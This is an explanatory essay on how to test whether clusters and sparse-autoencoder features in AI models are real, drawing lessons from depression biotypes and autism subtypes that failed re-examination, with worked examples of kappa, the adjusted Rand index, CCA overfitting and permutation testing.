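# Testing whether clusters and features found inside AI models are real, in light of disease subtypes that did not replicate

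## What is being claimed when a cluster or a feature is called real?

Cluster analysis is the branch of statistics that sorts unlabelled items into groups. A cluster is a group whose members are more like one another than like the rest, according to the method used. Medical researchers apply cluster analysis to symptoms, blood tests and brain scans to look for data-driven subtypes, which are groups of patients that an algorithm finds in measurements rather than groups that doctors defined in advance. They have reported such subtypes of depression, autism and sepsis (organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection), with statistics to support them, but many did not hold up when researchers re-examined them.

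Researchers in interpretability, who study what happens inside AI models, face a similar problem. They cluster a model's internal states, or they train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks those states into thousands or millions of parts called features. Someone then gives a feature a label such as "deception". The model may contain nothing that matches the label, because the method itself may have created the structure, but readers naturally assume there is a match. To test for this, we first need to specify what "real" means, because the word covers at least four claims, any of which can be true while another is false.

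### How clustering works

K-means, one of the most widely used clustering methods, groups items around k centres, where the researcher chooses k. Each item is a list of measurements, treated as a point in a space with one dimension per measurement. The method assigns each point xᵢ to a centre c(i), choosing centres and assignments to minimise the sum of squared distances, Σ‖xᵢ − c(i)‖². The computer starts with k guessed centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its assigned points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Different starting guesses can give different results, so analysts run the procedure many times and keep the result with the smallest sum.

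Hierarchical clustering builds a tree. The "bottom up" version starts with each item in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left. The "top down" version starts with all the items in one group and repeatedly splits it. Variants define "closest" differently. Ward's method, for instance, merges the pair of groups whose merger adds least to the sum of squared distances within groups. The researcher then cuts the tree at some height, and each branch below the cut is a cluster.

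K-means and hierarchical clustering return groups whatever the data look like. K-means with k set to five returns five clusters, and any hierarchical clustering tree can be cut at a height that gives five branches. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, observes that one could define "the true clustering" as the one that minimises the k-means sum. That definition would work for showing the users of an image database one typical picture per group, which only requires a good centre for each group. But a researcher looking for dense regions separated by empty space would need a different definition, because k-means can split such a region in half.

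Pinto, Marques and Lopez (2026), in *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space*, generated artificial data sets of 2,000 items and six variables, some of which contained no groups. Artificial or scrambled data that lack the structure in question are called a null model, and they show what a method reports when that structure is absent. On random data, k-means still produced clusters with distinct average profiles, and a plot of those profiles looked much like one from data with genuine groups. Different starting guesses led to different clusters, which was a sign that the clusters were not real. That sign was missing when the variables were correlated. Those data formed one elongated cloud, densest in the middle and without gaps, and k-means cut it into the same two halves from every start.

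The same paper also analyzes 8,360 university students' answers to six questionnaires about anxiety and related worries. K-means split the students almost evenly into 4,237 with low scores on all six and 4,123 with high scores on all six. Again, the split barely changed when the algorithm began from different starting points. Pinto and colleagues interpret this as a division of a continuum of severity. The resemblance to the simulation shows that a continuum is enough to produce this result, but it doesn't rule out distinct types of student. Anyone claiming that there are two types would need evidence other than the clustering.

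### Activations and the sparse autoencoder

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, and this list is again a point in a space. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the list has about 4,000 entries. Many of these entries, or neurons, respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a neuron that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

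The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more than d features, each with its own direction, some directions must overlap, and a reading along one picks up interference from the others. This can still work as long as few features are active at once, because most of the possible interference then doesn't occur.

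A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the packing. It takes in a list of activations x, converts it into a much longer list z in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds x from z:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₂ is a direction in the model's activation space, and the rebuilt activations x̂ are a sum of these directions, each weighted by the matching entry of z, plus a constant. The set of directions is the dictionary. A dictionary feature is one entry in it: a direction, together with the rule, supplied by the first equation, for when it is active. (Usage varies. As *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out, "feature" in this field may also mean a single neuron or a component of a circuit.)

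Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that adds up the sizes of the entries in z, and λ sets how much that sum counts. Without the penalty, the network could copy its input and separate nothing. But the penalty also shrinks entries that should be large. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) therefore replaced it with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero, and trained on reconstruction error. They used this method to train a dictionary of 16 million entries on the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4. Even the smaller dictionaries of the Llama Scope project, for Llama 3.1 8B, have 8 and 32 times as many entries as the model has dimensions.

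If each activation could use only one dictionary entry, always at strength one, and used whichever entry rebuilt it best, an SAE's reconstruction error would be exactly the k-means sum, with the dictionary entries as centres. SAEs also share the weakness of k-means, since training on any collection of vectors produces a dictionary of the size the researcher chose. Gao and colleagues note in passing that an infinitely wide autoencoder with a single active entry could rebuild its input perfectly by scattering entries densely over the whole space, while being "completely structure-less and uninteresting". So a low loss is not evidence that the dictionary entries match the model's own parts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, also distinguishes what the loss rewards, which is reconstruction and sparsity,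 from whether the dictionary matches any particular underlying structure.

Training produces directions without names, so researchers have to label them. Usually they search a large body of text for the passages that activate a direction most strongly, and then a person or a language model writes a phrase summarising them. Alternatively, they compare the direction with the model's output vocabulary and list the words it makes more likely. One GPT-4 feature is labelled "humans have flaws" because it is active on sentences such as those about a father who wasn't perfect.

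Such labels are easy to overrate. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automatic grader gave a high score to an explanation that covered every occurrence of "stop", because the score depended mostly on covering the cases where the feature is active and little on excluding the others. *Case Study*, an undated online assessment of SAE features as a class, makes the more basic objection that the top-activating passages cannot confirm a label derived from them. Cluster analysts know of a similar problem. If k-means has separated two groups on some variables, a significance test on those variables will tend to show a difference whether or not there are two populations.

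### Four claims

Psychiatrists have argued for decades about which of their diagnoses are real. The most useful distinction to come out of that argument is between validity and utility, which Kendell and Jablensky (2003) drew in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*. On their account, a diagnosis defined by its symptoms is valid only if a "zone of rarity" separates it from neighbouring conditions and from health, meaning that intermediate cases are uncommon. If a diagnosis is defined by something deeper, as Huntington's disease is by a gene, a clear qualitative difference at that level is enough. A diagnosis has utility if it gives nontrivial information about the likely course of the illness or the response to treatment, or leads to testable propositions about biological and social correlates.

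For Kendell and Jablensky, a category is either valid or not, whatever the context, while its utility comes in degrees and depends on who is using it. Schizophrenia, for example, may be an invaluable concept for a psychiatrist on a ward and of little help to a geneticist. They thought that most psychiatric diagnoses were useful and that few had been shown to be valid, though they added that hardly anyone had done the studies that could settle the matter. Diagnoses elsewhere in medicine can also be useful without marking a natural boundary. Blood pressure readings run continuously from healthy to dangerous, and doctors draw the line for high blood pressure on pragmatic grounds, yet no one proposes to give up the diagnosis.

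Some people use an older, less strict notion of validity, going back to Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, in which a diagnosis is valid if it fits external facts such as the disorder's course over time or its frequency among relatives. Kendell and Jablensky reply that a disorder could run in families and still have no clear boundary with normality. That seems right, and it is a reason to keep the two notions separate rather than argue over the word. *The DSM validation method and its decision points*, a recent paper on how the American diagnostic manual assesses its categories, still describes validity as contested, with no widely accepted definition.

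For clusters and features two more claims need separating out, which makes four. It helps to give them names.

*Discreteness* is validity in the strict sense just given, meaning that the data have gaps rather than forming a continuum. The closest equivalent for a dictionary feature is the claim that activations are sums of a few items from a fixed list, so that there is a right dictionary to find. Many researchers have hoped for this. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe the hope as a presupposition that a network has a "unique, objective decomposition", and argue from their experiments that it is probably mistaken.

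*Recurrence* means that a result comes back when something changes that should not matter, and stability is the degree to which it does. The change might be a new random seed, a fresh sample, added noise or a different algorithm, and some of these are much more severe tests than others. The halved cloud of Pinto and colleagues passed the mildest test perfectly, although the cloud contained no discrete groups. Failure to recur counts against the idea of one correct dictionary, but a feature that appears in one run and not in the next could still be something the model relies on that the second run missed.

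A claim of *mechanism* means that the model uses the structure when it computes. In an example from Lamsiyah and colleagues, a feature may predict whether a text is positive or negative, editing the feature may make the model's output more cheerful, and the model itself may rely on the feature to determine sentiment. Only the last of these is mechanism, and it doesn't follow from the first, because information can be present in the activations without any later layer using it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) therefore distinguishes a plausible sparse decomposition from the one the model actually uses, and relies on interventions to tell them apart. Even an intervention can mislead, since an edit sometimes works by activating a pathway that is dormant in ordinary operation. The closest medical counterpart of mechanism is the disease process that produces the symptoms.

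*Utility* means almost the same thing here as it does in psychiatry. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* treats features as "tags" on texts and uses them to compare the answers of different chatbots. It found that xAI's Grok 4 was more inclined than other leading models to point out ambiguities in a question. The features came from an SAE trained on a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, which was used only to process the texts. The finding doesn't require Grok to contain those features, or even Llama to use them. As in psychiatry, utility also depends on the purpose. Features that track which language a text is in are useful for controlling the language of a model's output, but they interfere with a search engine that should match texts by meaning across languages.

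These claims need to be kept separate because evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another. A category can also be real and leave no trace in the data. In Hennig's example, men and women answer an attitude survey in much the same way, so clustering the answers should not be expected to find the distinction between them. Hennig also holds that what counts as a "true" cluster always depends on the researcher's aims. This conflicts less than it seems to with Kendell and Jablensky's view that validity is all-or-nothing. The researcher chooses which measurements to take and how deep a dip between two groups must be to count as a gap. Once those choices are made, whether the gap exists is a question of fact, and the researcher can get it wrong.

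### How clusters and dictionary features differ

K-means and a hierarchical tree, once cut, put every item into exactly one group, but several dictionary features can apply to the same item. A sentence can be formal, French and about tax at the same time. In the SAE that Nick and Lily used, an average token activates 121 of the roughly 65,000 features, each to its own degree. Clusters are also usually few, whereas features outnumber the dimensions of the space they are in, so their directions cannot all be independent of one another.

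Some questions about clusters therefore need rewording before they can be asked about features. For example, it makes little sense to ask how far apart two features' members lie when most members of one may also belong to the other. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) also stresses that, among thousands of candidate features, many will correlate with any given property by chance alone. This problem is much worse in a search through a large dictionary of features than in a study that compares four subtypes on one outcome.

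Researchers can also combine clusters and features. Nick and Lily clustered texts by the features active in them, after discarding features irrelevant to the question. They could group 960 artificial news paragraphs by writing style or sentiment while ignoring the topic, but on real tweets the clusters did not match human labels for sentiment and emotion. Such results are open to doubt both because the features may be poor and because the clustering may impose groups on them.

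### Measuring agreement between two groupings

Claims of recurrence need a number for how well two groupings of the same items agree. The plain percentage of agreement flatters, because two groupings made by coin toss will agree on about half the items. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

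It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Suppose two analyses each divide 100 patients into groups A and B, as follows.

| | Second analysis: A | Second analysis: B |
|---|---|---|
| First analysis: A | 40 | 10 |
| First analysis: B | 10 | 40 |

The two analyses agree on 80 of the 100 patients. Each analysis puts half of the patients in each group, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.60.

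Kappa presumes that "A" means the same thing in both analyses. The numbers that a clustering algorithm gives to its clusters are arbitrary, and the two runs may not even have the same number of clusters. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) gets round this by looking at pairs of items and asking whether both groupings put the pair together:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that share a group in both groupings, and E is the number expected by chance given the group sizes. M is the number of pairs that share a group within each grouping, averaged over the two groupings. In the example, the four cells contain 780, 45, 45 and 780 pairs, so S = 1,650. Each grouping puts 2,450 pairs together, so M = 2,450. There are 4,950 pairs in all, so E is 2,450 × 2,450 / 4,950, or about 1,213. The ARI is therefore (1,650 − 1,213) / (2,450 − 1,213), or about 0.35.

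The same table scores 80 per cent on raw agreement, 0.60 on kappa and 0.35 on the ARI. With two groups of equal size, the ARI is close to the square of kappa, so it is lower whenever agreement is imperfect. Agreement on 90 patients out of 100, for example, would give a kappa of 0.80 and an ARI of about 0.64. A reader who compares a kappa from one paper with an ARI from another can easily conclude that the second result is worse when the level of agreement is the same. Neither measure applies directly to two SAE dictionaries, because they do not sort items into separate groups. Researchers must first match each feature in one dictionary with a counterpart in the other. Both measures also capture only agreement, which can be perfect even when the clusters are not real, as it was for the cloud that k-means cut in half, where the ARI between runs was 1.00.

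### Why compare with disease subtypes?

The clinical papers do not discuss dictionary features, so applying their lessons to features is an argument by analogy. The analogy is useful because medical researchers used some of the same algorithms, reported significance tests and stability figures, and published named subtypes, which other teams then tested on new patients. Subtypes can also be compared with patients' outcomes and responses to treatment, which were not used in the clustering. Interpretability has much less of this history, and the medical cases let us examine which checks would have revealed the problem before publication.

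## What happened when the four brain-scan subtypes of depression were tested again?

Doctors diagnose depression when a patient has at least five symptoms from a list of nine, so two patients with the diagnosis may share only one symptom. Many researchers suspect that the diagnosis covers several disorders with different causes. *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression* (Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues, 2016) reported four subtypes, called biotypes, based on brain scans, and found that a patient's biotype predicted whether magnetic stimulation of the brain would help. In *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019) ran nearly the same analysis on other patients. They got equally impressive results, but showed that the analysis produces such results even when brain and symptoms are unrelated and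 the patients don't fall into distinct groups.

### From 33,000 connections to four groups

Drysdale and colleagues scanned patients at rest with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They divided the brain into 258 regions and calculated how closely the activity in each pair of regions rose and fell together. Researchers call this correlation functional connectivity, or a connection. Each patient's scan yielded about 33,000 of these correlations, one for each pair. A clinician also rated each patient on the 17 items of the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of depressive symptoms.

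The search for subtypes used 220 patients from two sites. All were in a depressive episode and had tried at least two antidepressants without success. Grouping them on all 33,000 connections could have sorted them by something irrelevant to depression, such as brain size, so the team kept only connections that correlated with at least one of the 17 symptoms (P < 0.005). According to Dinga and colleagues, who asked the corresponding author, this left just under 180 connections.

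The next step was canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a method for relating two sets of measurements taken on the same people. CCA gives every symptom a weight and every connection a weight. Each patient then has a symptom score and a brain score, which are the two weighted sums. The method chooses the weights that make these scores correlate as strongly as possible across patients:

ρ = max corr(Xa, Yb), over all weights a and b

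X is the table of symptoms, with one row per patient, and Y is the table of connections. The maximum, ρ, is the first canonical correlation. CCA then finds another pair of scores with the highest possible correlation, on condition that they are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. No trial and error is necessary, because the squared correlations are the eigenvalues of a matrix that can be calculated directly:

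R = R_YY⁻¹ R_YX R_XX⁻¹ R_XY

Here R_XX and R_YY hold the correlations within each set of variables, and R_XY and R_YX hold those between the sets.

In the 220 patients, one brain score correlated with loss of pleasure and slowed movement, and another with anxiety and insomnia. The squared correlations between brain and symptom scores were 0.91 and 0.95. Drysdale and colleagues then clustered the patients by their two brain scores, using hierarchical clustering with Ward's method. They chose four groups, or biotypes, which gave the highest ratio of variance between groups to variance within them and left each group large enough to study. The smallest held 20 per cent of the patients and the largest 34 per cent. The biotypes differed in symptoms. For example, biotypes 1 and 4 had more anxiety, and biotypes 3 and 4 had more loss of pleasure.

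The team also checked the biotypes on data not used in the clustering. They sorted left-out patients into the four groups using brain scans alone, and in 92 such patients the groups had symptom profiles like the original ones. When 50 patients were scanned again some weeks later, 90 per cent were assigned to the same biotype. In both checks, the team was assigning new scans to groups that already existed. Re-derivation, which means running the whole discovery procedure on new data, is a harder test because the same groups have to emerge again.

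The result with the most obvious practical value was that patients in some biotypes improved with treatment much more often than patients in others (P = 0.000011). The treatment was transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head sends magnetic pulses into the brain, and 124 patients received it for about five weeks.

| Biotype | Patients treated | Symptom score fell by more than 25% |
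|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33 (82.5%) |
| 2 | 16 | 4 (25.0%) |
| 3 | 41 | 25 (61.0%) |
| 4 | 27 | 8 (29.6%) |

A classifier that used both connections and biotype was 89.6 per cent accurate at predicting who would improve, compared with 78.3 per cent for connections alone and 62.6 per cent for symptoms alone. The combined classifier did about as well on 30 further patients.

### A correlation of 0.99 from unrelated data

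Dinga and colleagues used scans of 187 Dutch patients with depression, an anxiety disorder or both. The patients had rated their own symptoms on a questionnaire, from which the team took the 17 items closest to those of the Hamilton scale. Of 37,675 connections, they kept the 150 that correlated most strongly with any symptom, to match the original study's ratio of connections to patients. CCA gave canonical correlations of 0.99 and 0.97. The standard significance test, which Drysdale's team had also used, gave a p-value below 0.0001.

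They then ran a permutation test on the whole pipeline. They shuffled the symptom ratings among the patients to break any real link between scans and symptoms, selected 150 connections afresh, and ran CCA again. They did this 1,999 times. The first correlation was at least as high as in the real data in about 64 per cent of the shuffled data sets (p = 0.64), and the second was in 99 per cent (p = 0.99).

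A further check produced the same result. The team selected connections and fitted weights on nine tenths of the patients, then tested those weights on the remaining tenth, repeating the process until every tenth had been tested. The correlations in the test patients averaged 0.07 and −0.07.

CCA could reach a correlation of 0.99 without any real link because it had so many weights to adjust. Even if a symptom score were pure noise, the best weighted sum of 150 unrelated connections in 187 patients would account for 150/186 of its variance on average, or 81 per cent, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.90. CCA can also pick the best mix of 17 symptoms, which raises the correlation close to 0.99. Textbooks recommend at least 10 patients per variable for CCA, but the pipeline had about 1.3 by Dinga and colleagues' count.

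A significance test should allow for this, because it compares a result with what unrelated data would give for the same number of patients and variables. But the standard test for CCA assumes that nobody used the symptoms to choose the variables. The Dutch data had 640,000 pairings of a connection with a symptom. Even if every pairing were noise, the best 150 would show correlations of roughly 0.27 or more, and these would count as evidence in the test. In the original study, about 2,800 pairings would pass the threshold of P < 0.005 by chance alone. The standard formula is also an approximation, and it is inaccurate when there are nearly as many variables as patients.

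Shuffling avoids both problems, as long as the team repeats the selection in every shuffled data set. If the team had selected the connections once, on the real data, and shuffled only before the CCA step, the real data would have had an advantage over the shuffled data, and the p-value would again have been too small.

The same remedy applies to searching a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, where some features will match any property by chance. A researcher who picks the features most active on deceptive text and tests them on the same text would need to shuffle the "deceptive" and "honest" labels repeatedly and redo the entire search after each shuffle.

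### Three clusters in a cloud without clusters

Dinga and colleagues next clustered their patients on the two brain scores, trying different numbers of groups. They compared the results on two validity indices, which are higher when groups are tight and far apart. The Calinski-Harabasz index, which Drysdale's team had used, was highest for three groups, at 109. The silhouette index was also highest for three groups, at 0.34.

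An index that peaks at three shows that three groups fit better than two or four, but not that they fit better than no groups at all. To test that, the team generated artificial patients from a single Gaussian distribution (a bell-shaped cloud with no groups in it) with the same spread as the real brain scores. They drew 187 points at a time, clustered them in the same way and recorded the best index values. The Calinski-Harabasz index was at least as high as the real one in 45 per cent of these samples, and the silhouette was in 19 per cent. The Dutch data therefore gave no reason to believe there were three groups. Drysdale's team had not run such a test, and Dinga and colleagues thought the original scatter plot looked more like one continuous cloud than four clusters.

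The groups were also unstable. When Dinga and colleagues left out one patient and repeated the selection, the CCA and the clustering, the remaining patients moved to new positions on the plane and the groups changed. They show this in a plot but don't report a measure of agreement such as the adjusted Rand index (ARI). The clusters had looked stable under resampling in the original study, but Drysdale's team resampled only after selecting the connections and running CCA. This kept the patients' positions fixed, so the resampling did not test those two steps, which are the least stable.

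### How much of the original finding survives

FORRT's replication atlas, an online record of attempts to repeat published studies, lists one replication of the Drysdale paper, with the outcome "failed". That verdict would be too simple for the work of Dinga and colleagues, who say that theirs was not a direct replication. Their patients were less ill. At the time of the scan, 30 per cent were not depressed and another 34 per cent had only mild symptoms, and a quarter had an anxiety disorder without depression. The scans came from four sites rather than two, and the team cleaned the data with different software. If a link between brain and symptoms exists only in severe depression, or differs between depression and anxiety, the team could have missed it in this sample. They reached similar conclusions when they left out the patients who had only anxiety, but this also made the sample smaller.

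The Dutch results are weak evidence about the original 220 patients but much stronger evidence about the method. The shuffled data and the Gaussian samples contained nothing to find, yet they still produced high correlations and a "best" number of clusters. High correlations and a peak in the index had been two of the main reasons for believing in the biotypes, but neither can distinguish four biotypes from none.

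The original paper's results for the 92 left-out patients are harder to dismiss. The sorting used only their scans, yet they had the expected symptoms. Dinga and colleagues accept that this could not happen without some real relationship between brain and symptoms. But the same result could occur without separate groups. If symptoms change gradually across the plane of brain scores, any four regions will differ in their average symptoms, and new patients sorted into those regions will differ in the same way.

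Dinga and colleagues also did not retest the response to magnetic stimulation. Treatment outcomes had no role in forming the clusters, so the differences in the table are external evidence that the brain scores carry useful information. But the 124 treated patients seem to be the Toronto part of the 220 in whom the original team found the biotypes, so the table doesn't show that the differences would hold in new patients. The 30 further patients are too few to settle this, and they were used to test the combined classifier, not the biotypes alone.

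Even if the treatment result holds, it could reflect a continuum rather than four distinct groups. Dinga and colleagues think the chance of responding to treatment probably changes smoothly with the brain scores. If so, dividing patients into biotypes makes predictions worse, because a small change in scores that moves a patient across a border could lower the predicted chance of response from 80 to 20 per cent. They would rather use the scores directly and set adjustable cut-offs, as doctors do with blood pressure. The biotypes may therefore be useful even if they are not distinct groups. A trial could test whether the four labels or the two continuous scores better predict response in new patients.

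In *Functional and Optogenetic Approaches to Discovering Stable Subtype-Specific Circuit Mechanisms in Depression*, Grosenick, Shi and colleagues from the original group replied to the question about the correlations. They split the same 220 patients at random 1,000 times, each time fitting CCA on 90 per cent and testing it on the rest. Ordinary CCA did best with only 20 connections, where the median correlation in the held-out patients was 0.557. As they added connections, the correlation rose towards 0.9 in the fitted patients but fell towards 0.1 in the held-out patients. The original analysis used nearly 180 connections, which put it at the overfitted end of that range.

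The team then tried regularised CCA, which adds a constant to the diagonal of the within-set matrices before inverting them. This discourages large weights, which often depend on chance patterns in the sample. With 160 connections, the median held-out correlation rose to 0.735, far above the 0.07 in the Dutch data. This is good evidence that connectivity and symptoms are related in these patients. The exact value is probably too high, because the team chose the number of connections and the regularisation strength by their performance on the same held-out splits. The held-out patients also came from the same two sites as the patients used to fit the model.

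To see whether the Dutch sample could explain the difference, Grosenick and colleagues assembled a similar group of 184 patients. About a quarter had only an anxiety disorder, some were in remission, and the scans came from four scanners. In this group they tested for correlations between single connections and single symptoms, without CCA. Ten of 16 symptoms still had more correlations than expected by chance. The effects were small, though, and the original patients had shown such an excess for 14 of 16 symptoms, so a mixed sample does seem to weaken the signal.

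This reanalysis answers much of the doubt about the correlations but not the doubt about the clusters, since strong correlations would also appear if patients varied along a continuum. Grosenick and colleagues themselves write that CCA scores can be used either to define subtypes or to rate patients along continuous dimensions.

### Six methods on the same people

Drysdale's biotypes are one of many proposed ways of dividing up depression, and the proposals rarely match. In *Comparing Data-Driven Subtypes of Depression Informed by Clinical and Neuroimaging Data*, Hannon, Jarukasemkit and colleagues (2025) applied six published methods to the same 2,276 people with depression in UK Biobank, a large British health study, so that differences between patient samples could not explain any mismatch. Two of the methods use symptoms, two use brain structure and two use functional connectivity, including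 a version of Drysdale's. The team registered its main analyses in advance, and Drysdale's group helped them apply its method.

The six groupings had almost nothing in common. The average ARI between pairs was 0.006, where 0 is the level of chance, and the highest was 0.029. Some of the overlaps were statistically significant, but in a sample this large even a negligible overlap can be. Setting the same number of groups for every method that allowed it made little difference.

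Hannon and colleagues then varied the algorithm and the measurements separately. The average ARI was 0.23 when different algorithms clustered the same measurements, and 0.005 when the same algorithm clustered different measurements. The choice of measurements therefore mattered far more than the choice of algorithm, even when the choice was between two sets of symptoms or two kinds of brain scan.

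Each method nonetheless looked reliable on its own. The team repeated the clustering on random subsets of 80 per cent of the participants, and the median ARI between these results and the full grouping ranged from 0.36 to 0.89, depending on the method. A researcher who had used only one method could have reported stable subtypes without knowing that five other methods would divide the same people differently.

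Drysdale's method did worst in the comparison with noise. Its clustering step was as stable on artificial Gaussian data with two variables as on the real data (p = 0.34), although the real data had a higher silhouette score. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean there are separate groups, because a single lopsided cloud can also differ from a Gaussian. The stability test was also lenient, because the replication team repeated only the clustering and kept the earlier steps fixed, as Drysdale's team had done.

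Some or all of the six groupings could still be real despite their near-zero agreement. If one method sorted people by blood group and another by sex, the ARI between them would also be close to 0, though both groupings would be real. Hannon and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that each method picks up a different source of variation and its groups differ mostly on measures similar to those used to form them. *Parsing clinical and neurobiological sources of heterogeneity* (2025) adds that several brain profiles may lie behind the same clinical picture. But the low agreement does rule out a single set of depression subtypes that any reasonable method would find. Dividing a continuum in six different directions would also give agreement near zero, so the comparison cannot show whether any of the groupings is discrete.

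The comparison was not a replication of the six original studies. UK Biobank participants are middle-aged or older, and their depression is mostly mild. Hannon and colleagues also used the same processed scans and the same definition of depression throughout, whereas the original teams made their own choices. These differences could weaken any one method, but they don't explain why methods applied to the same people disagree.

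### Biotypes from scans during tasks

In *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety*, Tozzi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid the weaknesses that Dinga and colleagues had exposed. They studied 801 people with depression or anxiety, 95 per cent of whom were not taking antidepressants. They used 41 measures from six brain circuits that earlier research had linked to these disorders, rather than searching tens of thousands of connections for the best ones. Some of the measures came from scans during tasks, such as looking at emotional faces or holding back a response. The team expressed each measure as a distance from the average of healthy people. Because they did not use symptoms to select the measures, they avoided the problem with the standard p-values in the earlier pipeline.

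Hierarchical clustering gave six biotypes, with between 15 and 258 members. The team compared their silhouette score, which measures how well separated clusters are, with the scores of 10,000 artificial data sets drawn from a single Gaussian with the same means and correlations as the real measures. Only 1.6 per cent of these scored as high (P = 0.016). On this test, which the Dutch data had failed, the six groups fit better than a single Gaussian.

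The groups are not well separated, however. The silhouette was 0.065 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that a typical person is as close to a neighbouring group as to their own. A value that low can be statistically significant even when there is no zone of rarity between the groups. Stability was mixed. The ARI was 0.80 in a test that left out one participant at a time, according to the methods section (the results section says a study), but it fell to 0.35 when the team left out 20 per cent of the participants.

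Tozzi and colleagues also ran their procedure on the inputs from three earlier biotype studies, including whole-brain connections like those Drysdale's team used, and none did better than the Gaussian null model. Their own measures also failed when they left out the ones from tasks. This tested the inputs more than Drysdale's full pipeline, but it fits Hannon and colleagues' finding that the inputs largely determine the result. One of the earlier sets of inputs, based on connections of a region called the angular gyrus, gave a higher silhouette than the six biotypes but still did no better than the null model. A silhouette is therefore hard to interpret unless we know what value data without groups would give.

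The six biotypes differed in symptoms, performance on cognitive tests and response to treatment, none of which had been used in the clustering. The group with an overactive cognitive control circuit did better on the antidepressant venlafaxine than the others, with 64 per cent responding. But most of the differences in symptoms were small, and most did not reach significance again when the team split the sample. The treatment trials had too few patients to repeat their comparisons, and Tozzi and colleagues ask readers to treat those results with caution until others have tested them in new samples.

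Researchers continue to announce new subtypes. In March 2026, *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* reported three among 828 patients, found by running a clustering algorithm on the output of a neural network trained on brain scans. The paper also compares the groups' symptoms and shows their brain patterns in an independent data set. It supports the choice of three groups with the silhouette and another validity index, which both favoured that number. But both of Dinga and colleagues' indices also favoured three groups, in data that could have come from a single cloud of patients with no separate groups.

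## What did autism researchers check before announcing subtypes?

A second team reran the analysis behind the depression biotypes. Few autism subtypes have been rechecked in that way. Autism is diagnosed in people who have difficulties with social communication together with repetitive behaviour or unusual sensitivity to sounds, lights or touch. They differ widely in language, intelligence and the help they need. Until 2013, the American diagnostic manual listed several subtypes, including Asperger syndrome, but doctors could not clearly distinguish them and the manual dropped them. Many researchers have tried to find better subtypes by clustering.

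*Validation strategies for subtypes in psychiatry* (Agelink van Rentergem, Deserno and Geurts, 2021) reviewed 156 attempts to find autism subtypes, published between 2001 and June 2020. Sample sizes ranged from 17 to 20,658 people, with a median of 190. Almost every study clustered a different set of measurements, such as questionnaire scores, language tests, facial features or gene activity. Even so, 82 per cent of the results had two to four subtypes.

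That narrow range is weak evidence that the studies found the same subtypes. Three groups based on sensory sensitivity and three based on language may divide the same people in unrelated ways, as the six methods did in Hannon and colleagues' study of depression. Only two of the 156 articles reported a single group, and in both it was one result among several. This could mean that autism nearly always divides into subtypes, or that the methods rarely allow any other result. The silhouette, for example, can't be calculated for a single group.

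### Seven ways to check a subtype

Agelink van Rentergem and colleagues sorted the checks they found into seven strategies and counted how many studies used each.

| Strategy | What the researchers do | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-method replication | Cluster the same data with a second method | 13% |
| Subtype separation | Measure how distinct the subtypes are, or how certain each person's membership is | 38% |
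| Independent replication | Repeat the analysis on a second sample of people | 9% |
| Temporal stability | Repeat the analysis on the same people at a later date | 3% |
| External validation | Compare the subtypes on variables left out of the clustering | 88% |
| Parallel validation | Repeat the analysis with other measures of the same traits | 6% |
| Predictive validation | Compare the subtypes on left-out variables measured at a later date | 3% |

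No study used all seven checks. Most used one or two, and eight used four. The reviewers counted borderline cases, so the shares are high estimates. They also recorded whether a team ran a check, but not whether the subtypes passed it.

Cross-method replication takes little extra work because it needs no new data. Hu and Steinberg applied four methods to the same interview scores to see whether the number of subtypes stayed the same. But most teams that tried this paired similar methods, such as k-means and hierarchical clustering, and two methods that both look for compact groups may divide a continuum in the same place.

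Researchers can measure how well subtypes are separated with a validity index such as the silhouette. They can also use latent class analysis, the most common method in the review, which gives each subtype its own probability distribution and calculates each person's probability of belonging to each subtype. If most people have a probability near 1 for one subtype, the subtypes hardly overlap under that model.

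For independent replication, one team recorded the sleep of autistic pupils at two schools and clustered the data from each school separately, deriving the groups afresh each time. Both analyses produced a group of stable sleepers and a group of unstable ones. The reviewers also counted studies as independent replications if they only evaluated their first result on new people, so the share that repeated the discovery itself may be below 9 per cent.

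Stability over time is rarer still. Georgiades and colleagues clustered 280 young children around the time of diagnosis and found three subtypes. When they repeated the clustering when the children were six, they found two subtypes, and neither matched any of the original three.

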